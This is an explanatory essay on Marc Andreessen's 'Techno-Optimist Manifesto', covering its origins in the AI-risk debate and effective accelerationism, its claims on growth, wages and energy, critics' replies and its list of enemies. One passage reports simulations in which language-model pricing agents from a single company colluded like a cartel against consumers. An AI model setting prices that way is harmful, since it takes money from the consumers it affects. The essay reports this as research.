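# Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto": its claims, its list of enemies and its patron saints

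## What the manifesto is and where it came from

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is an essay of about 5,200 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023. It appeared on his Substack newsletter and on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded. Andreessen argues that technology, driven by free markets, is the main source of human welfare and that people should speed it up, a view he calls techno-optimism. He also names the ideas he blames for slowing technology down, and he ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" where a reader might expect references.

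### Andreessen and his firm

As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993. Mosaic became the foundation of Netscape, the company he co-founded next. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* calls Netscape the defining company of the early internet. In 2009, he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm a16z. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and make their money on the few that grow very large.

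a16z has bought into cryptocurrency on a large scale, and it put $400 million into Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. It was also an early backer of Substack, as the interview *Marc Andreessen on the front foot* mentions. AI is now a large part of the picture: a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) links to announcements of investments in two AI companies, TypeSafe AI and Cognition. When the manifesto came out, Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out.

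Critics have emphasized these holdings. The newsletter Disconnect presented Andreessen's enthusiasm for AI, in an essay four months before the manifesto, as a new story to replace crypto after its collapse. The columnist Adam Lashinsky called the manifesto a "self-serving cry for help". The charge of self-interest gives readers a reason to check the manifesto's claims, but it cannot settle whether they are true. Andreessen never mentions cryptocurrency in the manifesto, which would be a strange omission if he were writing to promote a16z's investments. The charge fits his argument about AI much better, since giving AI companies more freedom would tend to help those investments whether or not the argument is sound.

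Three earlier essays by Andreessen led up to the manifesto. "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) predicted that software companies would take over large parts of the economy. "It's Time to Build" (April 2020) called for new American investment in every sector at the start of the pandemic, and its title is also the manifesto's last line before the list of patron saints. "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023) argued that fears about AI amount to a moral panic.

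### The quarrel over slowing AI

The June essay joined a public argument about AI that had intensified that spring. One side feared existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, mainly from AI systems that people could no longer control. Some wanted AI developers to pause their work, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and an open letter named extinction as a risk of AI. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged Congress to regulate the technology. The European Union already had a draft AI law. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen said that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and that he could not let it go unanswered.

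His answer ran to almost 7,000 words. He took the five risks of AI that people raise most often and said four of them were not real: that AI will kill us, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or produce ruinous inequality. He accepted the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023). But he added that the same is true of every tool since fire and rocks. He divided the people calling for limits into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of the alarm.

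He also objected to companies filtering what chatbots may say. According to Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, he reasoned that AI will probably become the "control layer" for everything, so whoever sets its values gains enormous power, and that removing even terrible content invites demands to remove more. Andreessen conceded that every platform needs some limits, such as a bar on incitement to violence. Gordon noted that he gave no specific case of AI censorship that had gone too far. In a follow-up podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) argued for leaving AI's future to the free market.

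Replies to the June essay came within weeks. One was "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI" by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen in February. Patel thought it obviously false that people completely control any system they build. Andreessen reportedly blocked Patel on Twitter for criticising the manifesto, but Patel's rebuttal was a response to the June essay. Leonhard (2023) linked to the rebuttal on 28 June, before the manifesto existed.

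In *The Dial of Progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a more sympathetic critic tries to explain why a clever man like Andreessen would argue so loosely. The critic supposes that Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen see public debate as too crude for exceptions. On this view, society has a single dial that sets how freely people may build anything, from houses to power stations to AI. Talk of AI's dangers turns the dial down everywhere, and the rules that follow protect established companies without preventing a catastrophe. A person who believes this will cheer for progress in general and won't much care whether each argument holds. The critic would turn such a dial all the way up, but still asks Andreessen's side to stop using bad arguments, because surviving AI depends on getting the details right. This guess about motive, which Andreessen has not confirmed, predicts fairly well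 the manifesto he published in October, which leaves housing aside but treats energy, AI, growth and population as rising or falling together.

By then Andreessen had also adopted the label "e/acc", which he put in his social media profile in 2023. It stands for effective accelerationism, an online movement that four pseudonymous Twitter accounts launched in a newsletter in May 2022. Accelerationism is a much older family of doctrines in favor of speeding up capitalism and technology, and its best-known theorist is the philosopher Nick Land. The name "effective accelerationism" also plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of whom worry about extinction from AI. Supporters of e/acc want AI developed as fast as possible. They generally think the existential risk is negligible, and that if it were real, many AI systems competing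 in a market would be safer than government control. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels".

### The text

The manifesto has 15 headed parts, from "Lies" to "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", and most paragraphs are a sentence or two long. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, counted "We believe" 113 times and compared the line breaks to a poem's. Roberts (2023), also at Fortune, found the style more notable than the substance. The political scientist Henry Farrell, quoted in Jabberwocking's *Progress is good*, saw the style as a sign that the text is less a political manifesto than an "apostolic credo", a statement of faith.

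The manifesto has no notes or links. Andreessen offers the patron saints "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations" and tells readers that reading their work will make them techno-optimists too. He quotes people ranging from Adam Smith to Carrie Fisher and gives a few numbers, such as the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. He names at most a person as the source of a number, without citing a book or page.

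Underneath the refrain is an argument, and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, presents it roughly in this order:

1. Growth is progress. Societies "grow or die", and everything good follows from growth.
2. Growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can supply growth for ever.
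3. Free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy. Combine the two and you get what Andreessen, borrowing from Land, calls the techno-capital machine: falling prices free up money, people spend it on new things, and entrepreneurs invent more to meet the demand.
4. The machine runs on intelligence and energy. If AI and nuclear power make both extremely cheap, nearly all goods become cheap too, and humanity can grow to 50 billion people or more.
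5. Slowing technology therefore does harm. On AI Andreessen goes furthest, and calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".
6. The obstacle is bad ideas, and the people who hold them can change their minds. "Become our allies", he asks them.

The first four steps are mostly claims about economics and energy, and evidence can test them. The fifth is the weakest. Even if AI would save many lives, we can conclude that slowing it would cause more deaths on balance only if AI would not also end a comparable number. David Meyer, a Fortune journalist, raised this objection when he asked about the lives AI could "just as theoretically end". Andreessen had tried to answer it in June, but the manifesto uses the phrase "existential risk" only once, as the first entry in a list of names for what he calls a campaign of demoralisation.

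The third step is also odd. Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine never ends and spirals continuously upward, but a few lines later he endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", to ensure that the spiral continues. If the spiral could not stop, no one would need to propel it. He evidently thinks people can stop it, since the long attack on enemies near the end makes little sense otherwise.

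His definition is also broader than e/acc's programme, since someone could deliberately speed up the development of vaccines or reactors while wanting AI to go slowly. The manifesto never uses the term "effective accelerationism". Meyer still had good grounds for calling it an effective-accelerationist manifesto, because Andreessen rejects slowing AI in the line about murder and lists two of e/acc's founding accounts first among his patron saints.

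### Two disclaimers

Andreessen says that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", with followers on the left and right. He also says "we are not Utopians", and supports this with the economist Thomas Sowell's distinction between a "constrained vision", which takes people as they are, and an unconstrained one, which Andreessen associates with communism and rule by experts. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed both claims. Meyer argued that the course of a society's progress is inherently political, and that a world in which all physical goods cost as little as pencils is a utopia even if Andreessen doesn't call it one.

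Meyer is right about the politics. Andreessen opposes a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". He lists socialism and statism among his enemies and wants America and its allies to be militarily strong. These are political positions, though they don't all come from one party's programme, since he also writes that profits do not conflict with a welfare system for the vulnerable.

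The charge of utopianism is harder to support. Sowell's distinction concerns human nature, and a person can expect flawed, selfish people to produce very cheap goods, which is roughly what Andreessen thinks markets do. Still, he wants to drive intelligence and energy "both to infinity", which hardly seems constrained. He has continued to distance himself from utopians. In an April 2026 podcast, according to a16z's summary, he argued that AI utopians and doomers both expect change too soon because they overlook how messy a world of eight billion people is.

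### The first weeks

Bloomberg reported praise for the manifesto from Tobias Lütke, a co-founder of the e-commerce company Shopify, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the investor Steven Sinofsky. Axios thought Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if he had stopped before the list of enemies.

About a day after the manifesto appeared, Altman spoke at a conference in California. Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, compared the two men's statements and found them often close in substance. Both wanted abundant intelligence and energy, and both thought that safety concerns should not hold up the release of new technology. On basic income, Altman said it was "not enough", while Andreessen had written that it would turn people into zoo animals. Altman drew far less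 outcry, which suggests that some of the anger at Andreessen was about his manner. Jones thought there was more to it than style, and wrote that his kind of optimism leaves no room for doubt or debate. The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus made a similar complaint. He also called himself a techno-optimist, but took the term to include working on technology's risks instead of treating those who point them out as the enemy.

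On 25 October, Andreessen and Horowitz (2023) recorded answers to questions submitted on X (formerly Twitter) for the episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The episode notes invited listeners to join a "Techno-Optimist movement". The following month, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Lichtenberg (2023) described accelerationists and doomers in Silicon Valley and reported that Andreessen was posting the e/acc equivalent of "I told you so".

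a16z has kept the material in circulation. In August 2025 it posted a conversation in which Andreessen and Ellis (2025), in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, went over e/acc's roots in thermodynamics. On 1 January 2026 it reissued the question-and-answer episode by Horowitz and Andreessen, with new notes that leave out the invitation to join a movement.

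## Growth, markets and energy: the claims tested

Andreessen's loop starts from the claim that growth has three sources and that only technology can supply it for ever. Most growth economists would accept some version of this. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, adding machines to a fixed workforce brings smaller and smaller returns, so income per person can keep rising only if technology improves. But Andreessen's three sources leave out investment and schooling, and poor countries have grown quickly for decades by investing heavily and copying technology from abroad.

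Technology also depends on population, because new ideas come from people. The economist Charles Jones showed in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that in standard models a shrinking population produces fewer and fewer new ideas, until living standards stall. Andreessen partly accepts this, taking from the economist Julian Simon the view that people are "the ultimate resource". His solution is AI, which would add researchers without adding people. His promise of perpetual growth therefore depends on AI far more than the manifesto's opening suggests.

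### Is the population shrinking?

Andreessen writes that the total human population "may already be shrinking", but it is still growing. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024) gives the UN's central projection, a rise from 8.2 billion people to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. BRF's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, a Belgian news report from July 2026, put the population at a record high and rising. Even in the low-fertility case in Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), the population grows until 2053, when it reaches 8.9 billion.

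Andreessen is right about the direction of population growth. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier. But this trend counts against the last step of his loop, in which abundance leads to "a lot more people" and the planet "quite easily" holds 50 billion. So far, people have had fewer children as they have become richer, and the manifesto doesn't explain why birth rates would rise again. Even at 2% a year, close to the fastest growth on record, the population would take about 90 years to go from 8.2 billion to 50 billion.

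### Markets as a discovery machine

Andreessen next draws on Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can collect what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs, but that prices carry much of this knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to know why. High profits attract competitors, who push the price back down. Andreessen calls this a "discovery machine", and history supports his main point. After 1978, China's government let farmers sell surplus crops and gradually let private firms compete, and over four decades close to 800 million people left extreme poverty.

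The argument is much weaker as an account of where new technology comes from. Noah Smith, an economics blogger who endorsed the manifesto, explains why in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. An inventor bears the cost of a discovery, but most of the benefit goes to copycats and to later inventors who build on it. Economists call this a positive externality, and markets supply too little of anything that has one. Smith therefore wants more public research money, and credits government with a part in the internet, the Human Genome Project and mRNA vaccines. Andreessen's own career fits this pattern, since Mosaic came out of the federally funded National Center for Supercomputing Applications.

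Smith also points out that the transistor came from Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone monopoly whose profits could pay for work with no quick return. This is hard to reconcile with the manifesto, which lists monopolies among its enemies and claims that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Markets do undermine many monopolies by attracting rivals, but not reliably, which is why countries have competition law. Adam Smith, whom Andreessen quotes on the self-interest of butchers and bakers, warned that merchants in the same trade tend to conspire to raise prices.

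### Who gets the gains

Andreessen argues that competition turns new technology into falling prices, and cites as evidence William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. The figure comes from "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy", a 2004 working paper. Nordhaus reasoned that when an invention lowers costs, the inventor keeps the saving as profit except to the extent that rivals copy the invention and push prices down. He therefore inferred the inventor's share by comparing productivity growth with prices and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001.

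Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain and that rivals erode that profit by around 20% a year. If an invention saves $100 a year, its maker earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while buyers go on saving for as long as anyone uses it. Adding up the profits and savings, with less weight on later years, he put the innovators' share of the total gain at 2.2%. His 2005 revision, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that producers capture a tiny fraction.

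So Andreessen reports the number correctly, but it is an average. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* notes that the share varies from high in drugs to nothing in weather forecasting. His "QED" also claims more than Nordhaus measured. The other 98% goes to buyers as a group, and the estimate does not show which buyers gain or what happens to people whose trade the invention destroys. It also leaves out harm to third parties. If a new boiler makes electricity cheaper but the air dirtier, the estimate counts only the saving. Nordhaus would hardly dispute this, since he won his Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change and has long argued for a carbon tax.

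The 2% figure also depends on rivals competing the profit away, and recent research gives some reason to doubt that they always will. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) simulated markets in which language models set prices. It scored consumer welfare on an index from 0, where firms price like a joint monopoly, to 1, where each pursues its own interest. A market that mixed different companies' models scored 0.94, but markets made up only of Gemini agents, or only of Claude agents, moved money from consumers to firms as a cartel does. These are simulations, and even the high scores are less reassuring than they look, because in markets with GPT agents consumers gained from prices that drifted so far that firms lost heavily. For evidence from real firms, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites 2024 research in which the growth associated with AI investment was concentrated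 among larger firms.

### New demand, jobs and wages

Andreessen argues that falling prices leave people with money to spend and that, since human wants are infinite, "job growth can continue forever". But a want creates demand only when someone can pay, and machines may do the work of meeting it. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models the first problem in a service economy. Workers at one firm spend their wages at others, so each firm's payroll enlarges the whole market. A firm deciding whether to automate has no reason to count that benefit, so it can automate even when the economy would do better if it kept its staff.

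Andreessen's main argument about jobs is comparative advantage, Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a person can write 1 report or cook 4 meals, while an AI system can produce 100 of either. Each meal takes the person as long as a quarter of a report, but takes the AI as long as a whole report, so the person has the comparative advantage in cooking. If they trade each meal for half a report, the person can cook 4 meals and swap them for 2 reports, twice what an hour of writing would have produced. The AI's owner gets 4 meals for 2 reports, when using the AI to make them would have meant giving up 4 reports.

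Now suppose anyone can buy unlimited AI hours at $1 each. An hour yields 100 meals, so a meal costs one cent, and nobody will pay a person more than 4 cents for an hour of cooking. The person can still trade, and on better terms than before, since 4 cents now buys 4 reports. But it won't buy anything that AI has not made cheap. A room at $20 a night would take 500 hours of cooking. Comparative advantage preserves trade, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Few people will work for less than they can live on, so it can't guarantee "high employment regardless of the level of technology" either.

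Noah Smith gave the best reply to this in a later essay, "Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI" (2024). He argued that computing power is scarce, so its owners will use it where it earns the most. If reports sell for $5 each, an hour of AI writing earns $500, and an owner who switches that hour to cooking gives up $5 for every meal. Meals from an AI therefore cost $5 each, and the human cook can earn up to $20 an hour. In general, the wage can't exceed the price of an AI hour multiplied by the person's output as a fraction of the AI's, which is 4% here.

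This is a good argument, but the outcome depends on whether AI hours stay expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of the $500 hour fell at that rate, the cook's ceiling would drop from $20 to about $1.50 after one year and 12 cents after two. Demand for computing could grow fast enough to keep the price up, and so far people have kept finding more valuable uses for AI. But Smith's reply depends on that continuing, and comparative advantage alone doesn't ensure it.

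### Three hundred years of history

Andreessen's second argument about wages is that markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, so technology, "which raises productivity", must raise wages. This uses "productivity" in two senses. Technology reliably raises average productivity, which is total output divided by hours worked, but it may not raise marginal productivity, which is what one extra worker would add. If a warehouse replaces eight of its ten packers with robots and ships as many boxes as before, output per worker rises fivefold, but an extra packer may add almost nothing.

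Andreessen's account of wages leaves out labour's share of income. By definition, the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by that share, so if output per worker doubles while the share halves, wages stay the same. For most of the past 150 years the share changed slowly enough for wages to follow productivity, and this is the history Andreessen has in mind.

The pattern has not held for the full 300 years, however. In "Engels' Pause" (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared British output and wages during early industrialisation. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Historians dispute the early wage figures, and Gregory Clark's are more optimistic than those Allen used. On Allen's numbers, Andreessen is right about the long run, but a weaver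 born in 1780 would probably have died before wages rose substantially.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed but doesn't show mass unemployment, so Andreessen's forecast has held up on that point so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, though payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. The layoff count excludes people whom companies never hired, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The bank also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend. None of this shows what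 will happen once AI can do most jobs.

If some wages do fall, the gains could in principle pay for the losses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises total surplus while some workers' wages fall below their previous level. A tax on the workers whose skills AI makes more valuable could cover the shortfall throughout the transition. If a monopolist sells the AI, a tax on the monopolist's profits alone could not cover it at first, because early profits are too small. Andreessen does not object to a welfare system for the vulnerable, so he could accept such a tax, but he would have to give up the claim that technology by itself drives wages "up, not down".

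### Intelligence, energy and pencils

In the last step of the manifesto's loop, intelligence and energy feed each other until both are "too cheap to meter" and all physical goods cost as little as pencils. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the same phrase in 1954 to predict the future of electricity, but electricity never became that cheap.

The prediction looks much better for intelligence, and few others in the manifesto have done as well. In an example from Epoch AI's report, the cost of answering a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. These figures are for a fixed level of ability, though, and many users spend the savings on newer, more capable models, so their bills may not fall.

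Nothing similar has happened to energy, and cheap energy would lower prices less than Andreessen supposes. If energy makes up 10% of the cost of a chair, including the energy used to produce the wood and for transport, then free energy makes the chair at most 10% cheaper. Free intelligence could remove much of the labour cost as well. The cost of land and raw materials would remain, and people would bid up the price of whatever stayed scarce, so a house in a good location will not become as cheap as a pencil.

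### A thousand times more energy

Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then multiply it by 1,000. An American uses energy at an average rate of about 9 kilowatts, counting fuel, industry and transport as well as electricity. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight, where a terawatt is a billion kilowatts, and the comparison looks like this:

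| Case | Energy use | Compared with absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| The world today | about 20 TW | 0.02% |
| 8.2 billion people at the American level | 74 TW | 0.06% |
| The same, times 1,000 | 74,000 TW | 62% |
| 50 billion people at the American level | 450 TW | 0.4% |
| The same, times 1,000 | 450,000 TW | 375% |

The difficulty is waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or a computer, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. That radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. To shed 62% more heat, the planet would have to radiate at about 288 kelvin instead of 255, a warming of more than 30 °C before any feedback from water vapour or melting ice. With 50 billion people, the warming would exceed 100 °C.

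Clean power doesn't solve this, because all energy use produces heat. Solar panels are a partial exception, since they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they can't supply more than the 120,000 TW. Andreessen's preferred sources, fission and fusion, add all their heat to what the sun already supplies. Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast on energy and ecology, raised the waste-heat objection and called the manifesto "catastrophically energy blind", as illuminem quotes him. In Do the Math's *Our Ugly Magnificence* (2023), the physicist Tom Murphy also cited the thousand-fold increase and the 50 billion people as signs of delusion.

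Using most of this energy away from the Earth would avoid the physical problem, and 74,000 TW is only about one part in five billion of what the sun gives off. Andreessen does want to settle other planets, but he has the 50 billion people living on this one before the settlers leave, and he never says that the extra energy is for use elsewhere.

The first stage of his goal is far more reasonable. At 74 TW, waste heat would be small beside the warming from greenhouse gases, and billions of people would live much better. Slow Boring's *The case for more energy* argues for this milder position. It calls conservation a necessary evil from when more energy meant more oil and coal, and argues that countries should now aim to produce much more clean power. Robert Bradley Jr. (2023), a free-market energy writer, welcomed the manifesto for a different reason. In *"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (Marc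 Andreessen in the energy debate)*, he counted Andreessen among the critics of "climate alarmism". Bradley may have overestimated their agreement, since Andreessen's case for energy rests on zero-emission power and doesn't defend fossil fuels.

Andreessen writes that US carbon emissions per person are lower than they were 100 years ago, "even without nuclear power". The comparison is right. Emissions were roughly 16 or 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in the early 1920s, when coal heated homes and drove trains, and about 14 or 15 in 2023. But nuclear power supplies almost a fifth of US electricity. The effect on the climate also depends on total emissions, which have more than doubled in the US since the 1920s because the population has tripled.

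He also writes that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000 under Project Independence. In the speech that launched the project that November, Nixon set a goal of energy self-sufficiency by 1980 and asked for nuclear plants to be brought into service in six years instead of ten, but he didn't mention 1,000 plants. The number resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's forecasts at the time, which were predictions of demand and not a building programme. Andreessen's larger goal of 74,000 TW would take about 25 million large reactors, even counting all of their heat as useful, and the world has around 440.

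### What other readers made of it

Several readers who disliked the manifesto still agreed with much of its economics. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, thought a good deal of it true but not new. Andreessen's line about technology as a lever for making "more with less" is the textbook idea of productivity growth. In his book *On the Edge* (2024), the statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of the manifesto's roughly 108 statements. He found most of the rest exaggerated, and he rejected accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival. Silver's count is a fair measure of how much of the text is ordinary economics, but a poor way to judge the argument, because the statements he doubted include some of the most important ones.

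In *Nature Physics* in February 2024, the physicist Mark Buchanan called for a more practical optimism than Andreessen's, which he considered closer to utopianism. He argued that every technology has consequences that people must deal with, and he cited research on safer plastics and better recycling as the kind of progress that addresses them.

Smith's endorsement was the warmest of these verdicts, but he was largely endorsing his own version of techno-optimism. On Noahpinion he separates the belief that much useful technology remains to be found from the belief that technology will improve the world. A person can hold either belief passively, expecting it to come true whatever we do, or actively, expecting it to come true only if we choose the right policies. Smith holds both, mostly in the active form. He also defends competent bureaucracy, even some monopolies, and a large role for government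 in innovation, whereas Andreessen lists bureaucracy, monopolies and statism among his enemies.

Dave Karpf, a political scientist and no techno-optimist, replied that he agreed with both of Smith's active beliefs, and that one could restate them in a pessimist's voice without changing their content. To Karpf, this makes Smith a "tech pragmatist". He thinks Andreessen is instead defending a political project to shield investors and founders from democratic control. His example was Cruise, a driverless-car company that California had just ordered off the road. One of its cars had hit a pedestrian and driven on for another 20 feet, and the company had then lied to regulators about it. Karpf expected Andreessen to blame the regulators more than the company, and Smith to want real penalties, since a company that lies about accidents destroys the trust that new technology needs. Karpf's guess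 about Andreessen may be unfair, but he is right that Smith's version of techno-optimism has a place for regulators, while Andreessen's loop includes them only as something that slows it down.

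## The enemies: which ideas are named and why

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen turns from what he wants to what he thinks stands in the way. "We have enemies", he writes, and adds that these are bad ideas and not bad people. By Andreessen's account, a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked for six decades against technology and against life. He lists twelve names for it but defines none of them:

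| Phrase | Meaning | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A danger of human extinction or permanent ruin | The philosopher Nick Bostrom, 2002 |
| Sustainability | Meeting today's needs without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs | German forestry, 1713; a UN report of 1987 |
| ESG | Judging companies on their environmental, social and governance record | A 2004 report by the UN and about 20 financial firms |
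| Sustainable Development Goals | 17 goals on poverty, health, energy and so on | The UN's member states, 2015 |
| Social responsibility | The view that companies owe society more than profit and obedience to the law | A 1953 book by Howard Bowen for an American church council |
| Stakeholder capitalism | Running a company for its workers, customers and neighbours as well as its owners | Klaus Schwab, founder of the Davos meetings, 1971 |
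| Precautionary Principle | Acting against serious possible harm before anyone has proved it | West German environmental policy, early 1970s |
| Trust and safety | Preventing abuse, fraud and harmful content online | eBay, around 2000 |
| Tech ethics | The study of what engineers and companies should and shouldn't build | Norbert Wiener's writing on computers, around 1950 |
| Risk management | Estimating what could go wrong and limiting the damage | Corporate buyers of insurance, 1950s |
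| De-growth | Deliberately shrinking production in rich countries | The French ecological left, 1970s |
| The limits of growth | The claim that finite resources will end growth | A computer model for the Club of Rome, 1972 |

The manifesto then lists its enemies in a run of paragraphs beginning "Our enemy is". Some are things that almost nobody would defend, such as stagnation and corruption. Central planning, socialism and bureaucracy fit with the rest of the text, but the list also includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (companies getting the rules written in their own favour), which many critics of the technology industry oppose too. Andreessen also attacks "speech control" and says people are using Orwell's *1984* as an instruction manual.

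Andreessen is especially critical of the "know-it-all credentialed expert", whom he describes as unelected and playing God with other people's lives without suffering the consequences. Fortune (2023) suggested this would amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley over the past couple of decades, presumably because the description also fits many founders.

The last enemy is Nietzsche's Last Man, a contented person of the future who wants comfort and takes no risks. Andreessen quotes Nietzsche's description at length, and it probably explains the list better than any other entry. Much of what he dislikes is a loss of ambition, which he blames for problems ranging from slow regulators to falling birth rates.

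404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* read all this as e/acc's struggle between good accelerationists and evil "decels". Andreessen never uses that slang word in the manifesto. He writes "deceleration", which he names as an idea rather than a group of people.

### One origin and one motive

Andreessen says that many of the bad ideas derive from Communism and that the people who hold them suffer from ressentiment, Nietzsche's word for the bitterness of the weak, who come to call strength evil because they lack it. He offers no evidence for either claim and quotes no one who holds any of the twelve ideas.

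The manifesto's claim that many of these ideas derive from Communism fits de-growth best. De-growth's early French advocates were mostly anti-capitalists, and the Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito, one of its best-known defenders today, calls his version degrowth communism. The claim fits most of the other ideas poorly. Banks helped launch ESG, a former Fiat executive co-founded the Club of Rome, and risk management is older than the campaign the manifesto assigns it to. Communist governments favored both growth and nuclear power. The Sustainable Development Goals are also an odd fit for a campaign against growth, since they include a target of at least 7% annual growth for the poorest countries.

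The people behind these phrases also may not be on the same side. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifesto with texts from two organisations that Andreessen's list would lump together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI will probably kill everyone unless governments halt its development, while the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) works on present harms such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers. For each of the three texts, the paper examines what future it promotes, who wins and loses in that future, what role science has, and how much people can still change.

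MIRI and DAIR disagree about nearly everything. MIRI wants governments to control a global "off switch", while DAIR wants affected communities to decide which systems anyone should build, and regards talk of extinction as a distraction. So "existential risk" and "tech ethics" refer to rival programmes that compete for the same attention and money.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents a single likely future and a single remedy, which for Andreessen is free markets. This seems right about Andreessen, who rejects every alternative to the market in advance. It is less convincing about MIRI, since a warning that disaster will follow unless people act assumes that they can act. The study also examines only one text per camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to respond to harms they can observe and revise the rules as they learn,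 but concede that this may not work for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

Even if Andreessen were right about origins and motives, he would still have to answer the ideas, because someone who is bitter about rich technologists can still be right that a product is dangerous. Elsewhere in the manifesto he does answer the limits of growth, arguing that technology lets people make more with less. But he gives no argument against ESG, though a good one was available. "Aggregate Confusion" (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) found that the scores of six ESG rating agencies had an average correlation of only 0.54, so agencies can disagree widely about how responsible a company is.

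The manifesto also names "trust and safety" as an enemy. VentureBeat called the list shocking and objected to Andreessen treating trust-and-safety teams as enemies. He named the idea rather than the teams, but it is hard to oppose the idea and keep the people who carry it out. Meta, on whose board he sat, has said that about 40,000 people there work on safety and security, much of it on problems like fraud and child abuse. Andreessen's objection makes more sense for political speech. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the Covid virus, then reversed the policy when a laboratory origin became a respectable question. That is a reason to restrict what moderators may remove, and he could have argued for that without condemning the whole field.

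### Did precaution begin with nuclear power?

Andreessen gives a history for only one of the twelve, the Precautionary Principle, which he writes "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power". The usual account instead traces it to *Vorsorge*, German for foresight or provision, which became a guide for West German environmental policy in the early 1970s. The clean-air law of 1974 required the operators of industrial plants to take precautions against pollution without waiting for proof that a particular chimney had harmed someone. In the 1980s the government used the same reasoning to cut sulphur emissions from coal-fired power stations, which were killing forests.

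West Germany applied precaution to nuclear power while promoting it. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1959 already required *Vorsorge* (precaution) against damage from reactors, and the law's first stated purpose was to promote nuclear energy. In 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld the law in a case about a fast-breeder reactor, and held that citizens must accept whatever small risk remains after proper precautions. The country kept connecting new reactors to the grid until 1989.

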